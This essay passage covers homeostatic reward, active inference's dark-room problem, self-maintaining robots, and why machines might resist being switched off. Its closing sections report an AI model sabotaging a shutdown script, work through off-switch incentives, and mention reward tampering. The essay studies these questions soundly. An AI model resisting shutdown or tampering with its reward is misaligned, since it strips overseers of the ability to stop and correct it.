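### A reward for returning to a set point

Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin joined this kind of control to reinforcement learning in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). They wanted to explain why the same food is more rewarding to a hungry animal than to a full one. In the simplest version of their theory, let h be a bodily variable such as temperature, and h* its set point. The distance between them is

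D = |h* − h|

and the reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces that distance:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Take an animal with a set point of 37 °C that can warm itself by two degrees:

| Temperature before | Temperature after | Distance before | Distance after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 37 | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| 36 | 38 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 37 | 39 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

Nobody has to label warmth as good or bad, because its value depends on the animal's condition. Keramati and Gutkin's full formula combines several variables, such as temperature, water and sugar, and can give large shortfalls disproportionate weight. If the formula squares the distance from a target temperature of 37, for instance, warming from 35 to 36 earns a reward of 3, but warming from 36 to 37 earns only 1.

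The formula also prevents the vacuum cleaner's trick of undoing its work in order to earn the reward again. An animal that cooled itself from 37 to 35 in order to enjoy warming up would lose 2 and then gain 2. If later rewards count for a little less, say 0.9 times as much at each step, the round trip earns −2 + 0.9 × 2, or −0.2. More generally, if γ is this discount, the sum of all future rewards is

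Σ γᵗ rₜ = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the distance now and D₁, D₂ and so on are the distances later. The animal can't change D₀, so the only way to earn more reward is to stay closer to the set point, and sooner. Keramati and Gutkin proved this equivalence, which means that a learner pursuing reward and a body keeping itself stable can be doing the same thing.

But in a simulation, someone typed in the target of 37. If they change it to 20, the simulated animal will look for colder places, and the program will run just as smoothly.

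### Active inference and the dark room

Active inference, the theory behind *Generating Meaning*, expresses a set point as an expectation. The *surprise* of an observation o is −ln p(o), where p(o) is the probability that the agent's model gives it. An agent usually can't calculate this directly, so the theory has it reduce a related quantity, *free energy*:

F = −ln p(o) + K

K is never negative and measures how far the agent's beliefs about the causes of its observations are from the best beliefs it could hold. The agent reduces K by revising its beliefs, and it can reduce the surprise by acting to change what it observes.

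The best-known objection is the *dark-room problem*. An agent that wants to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there, which animals generally don't do. A curious agent has the opposite weakness, since a reward for prediction error makes it watch static for ever. Karl Friston, who developed the theory, replied with Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012). Surprise depends on what the agent expects, they pointed out, and an animal doesn't expect to spend its life starving in the dark. The following numbers are invented:

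| What the animal senses | Probability it expects | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Being fed in the light | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Being fed in the dark | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Being hungry in the light | 0.08 | 2.53 |
| Being hungry in the dark | 0.02 | 3.91 |

An animal that stays in the dark room has a surprise of 1.20 until it gets hungry and 3.91 from then on. If it goes out to look for food, its surprise falls to 2.53 during the search and to 0.51 once it has eaten. An animal that looks far enough ahead will therefore leave.

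The reply works only because the table already assigns a high probability to being fed. If someone gave "hungry in the dark" a probability of 0.97, the same agent would stay in the room and starve. The agent can't learn all these probabilities from experience either, because an animal that had gone hungry for a long time would come to expect hunger and stop looking for food. Some of the agent's expectations must therefore hold even when its experience contradicts them, and these act as its standards.

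Kiverstein and colleagues think the theory could still help engineers build agents with standards of their own. They admit that its mathematics also fits swinging pendulums, which have no goals, so they distinguish systems that one can merely describe as making inferences from systems that choose actions by their expected effect on future free energy. A simulated bacterium that learned to swim towards food is their example of the second kind. They also discuss Aguilera and colleagues' objection that the mathematics applies only when agent and surroundings influence each other symmetrically, whereas a real agent controls the exchange. Kiverstein and colleagues hope to answer the critics with models of systems that never settle into a steady state, but they say nobody has built such models yet.

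### Robots that can be damaged

Missing a set point in a simulation has no real consequences for the system, and one remedy is to give the system a body that can be harmed. Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, neuroscientists at the University of Southern California, proposed this in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). Engineers usually make robots as tough as they can, but Man and Damasio suggested building them from soft materials that can tear, with sensors throughout, so that a robot could detect damage and would have to look after itself. They had not built such a robot, but they hoped it would evaluate events by their effect on its own condition and might eventually have something like feelings.

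*Robot metabolism*, a 2025 paper by Philippe Wyder and colleagues at Columbia University, describes robots made of bars that can lengthen, shorten and join at the ends with magnets. A robot can grow by attaching bars that it finds nearby or takes from other robots. One pyramid-shaped robot picked up an extra bar, used it like a walking stick and moved downhill about two-thirds faster. Changing its own body is a step beyond the homeostat, which could change only its switches. But these robots can only collect parts that people have manufactured, whereas a cell takes in sugar and makes its own parts from it.

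A robot made of replaceable bars also raises the question of what is maintaining itself. Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, approached this question with simulated creatures called animats, which lived in a world 16 squares wide and 36 high. Blocks fell from the top, and an animat had to catch those of size 1 and avoid those of size 3. Each animat's brain had at most eight on–off elements: two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements. Albantakis ran evolution 50 times, for 60,000 generations each, and 13 runs produced animats that never made a mistake.

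Six of the 13 had brains with feedback, in which some elements influenced each other in both directions. In the others, signals passed only one way, from sensors to motors. Both kinds performed the task perfectly, and an observer could describe either as trying to catch small blocks. But Albantakis argues that only a brain with feedback contains a unified thing that could have a goal. She relies on *integrated information theory*, which uses a number, Φ, to measure how much a whole system constrains itself beyond what its parts do separately. Φ is zero for a one-way network, and she describes such a brain as a cascade of switches whose borders only an observer draws.

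The animats clearly show that behaviour alone doesn't reveal whether a goal belongs to a system. They don't show that feedback makes the difference, because that conclusion depends on a disputed theory. Two hidden elements that influence each other don't build or repair themselves, and no block could damage them. Albantakis chose which animats would survive, and she writes that they are still far from having goals of their own. When the task was harder, with two sizes to catch and two to avoid, evolution favoured brains with more feedback. If she is right about feedback, a demanding environment may therefore tend to produce the right kind of system even when nobody selects for it.

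### Whose set point is it?

A programmer might give the can-collecting robot a set point of 60% for its battery. As with the broiler chicken's appetite, who chose the number matters less than how it affects the robot. A charge of 60% keeps the motors running, while a set point of 0% would soon stop them. The battery standard is therefore a little more the robot's own than its standard for cans, which it could lose and run just as well. The battery standard would be even more its own if the robot wore out without maintenance and had to find and fit its own spare parts.

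A standard of this kind also answers Russell and Norvig's worry that an agent judging itself would lower its standard or deceive itself about the results. A simulated animal can do either without harm. If it could hold a lamp to its own thermometer, for example, it would raise the reading and therefore its reward. But a real animal that convinces itself it has eaten will starve, because its survival depends on the actual state of its body. No programmer or judge has to detect the mistake. This protection covers only matters of survival, so a robot could still deceive itself about how many cans it had collected.

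For software, the battery, hardware and skills that Rafiee and Sutton mention as things to maintain are not quite like a body. A program in a data centre could monitor the cooling fans and order new disks before the old ones failed, but if it neglected the machines it runs on, a copy elsewhere would survive. It could instead practise skills it was about to forget, since a neural network often loses old abilities as it learns new ones. But if it forgot how to multiply, it would keep running, and its owners could restore an earlier version.

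Because a program can be copied and backed up, very little can threaten its existence. To make software vulnerable, engineers would have to remove the protections that make it useful. They could give an agent a budget, have it pay for its own computing, and delete it when the money ran out. The agent would then have to earn money to keep running, but only because of a rule that somebody could suspend.

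Software can also act as if it were in danger without maintaining anything. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami had language models control characters in a simulated world. Each character used up energy and died when it ran out, but its death had no effect on the model controlling it. When the researchers told the characters to fetch treasure and the route led through deadly poison, the share that complied fell from 100% to 33% in some models. The models were trained on a great deal of writing in which people avoid death, which is probably enough to explain the drop.

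### Reasons to resist being switched off

If a machine's standard is its own continued existence, being switched off is a failure by that standard. A machine with a different goal may also have a reason to avoid being switched off. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep itself running, and Stuart Russell's example is a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. The robot no longer has that reason once it has delivered the coffee, but a self-maintaining machine would always have it because its task is never finished.

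In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun replied to such worries by arguing that animals want to survive because evolution selected for it, and that a machine won't have this drive unless someone builds it in. That may reassure people about other machines, but it supports the worry about the robots that Man and Damasio proposed, which are designed specifically to have something like this drive.

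The evidence also suggests that a survival drive isn't necessary. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of mathematics problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it finished. The model interfered with the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. The model had no body to look after. It may simply have learned in training to get around obstacles to finishing a task.

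Another reply is that a machine uncertain about what people want would have reason to let them stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a robot whose goal is to satisfy a person's preferences, but which doesn't know exactly what they are. Suppose its plan has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm. If it goes ahead regardless, the expected benefit is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 units. If it lets the person switch it off whenever the plan is harmful, the expected benefit is 0.6 × 10, or 6 units, so it does better by leaving the switch alone.

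The calculation changes if being switched off is also bad for the robot by its own standard. Let L be how bad it is. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 6 − 0.4L, which is less than 2 once L is greater than 10. A robot with a mild interest in its own survival would still accept the switch, but one that cared more about surviving than about the harm it might do would not. Man and Damasio suggested giving their robots empathy, so that harm to others would also feel bad to them. Empathy would make the harm count for more in this calculation, but engineers would still have to balance it correctly against the robot's interest in survival.

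A homeostatic machine need not have any incentive to avoid being switched off. Under Keramati and Gutkin's reward, an agent at 37 degrees has nothing further to gain, so it loses no reward by being switched off. At 35 degrees, it would lose the 2 units it could have earned by warming up. If it expected to get cold and stay cold, it would receive more reward by being off. All this assumes that the designers assign zero reward to time spent off. They could instead reward the agent for every minute it runs, which would give it an incentive to stay on.

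In the Brain Inspired interview, Jaeger gives a simpler reason not to worry, which is that people can switch a machine off at any time. They usually can, but a machine with a reason to prevent this might find a way.

A machine that can be off for a month and then carry on as before is easy to control, but it is not precarious in Jonas and Di Paolo's sense. Most cells cannot stop their chemistry and restart it later, which is why so much matters to them. Engineers can make shutdown harmless to a machine by ensuring it has nothing to lose, but on the enactive view this also removes its reason to have standards of its own.
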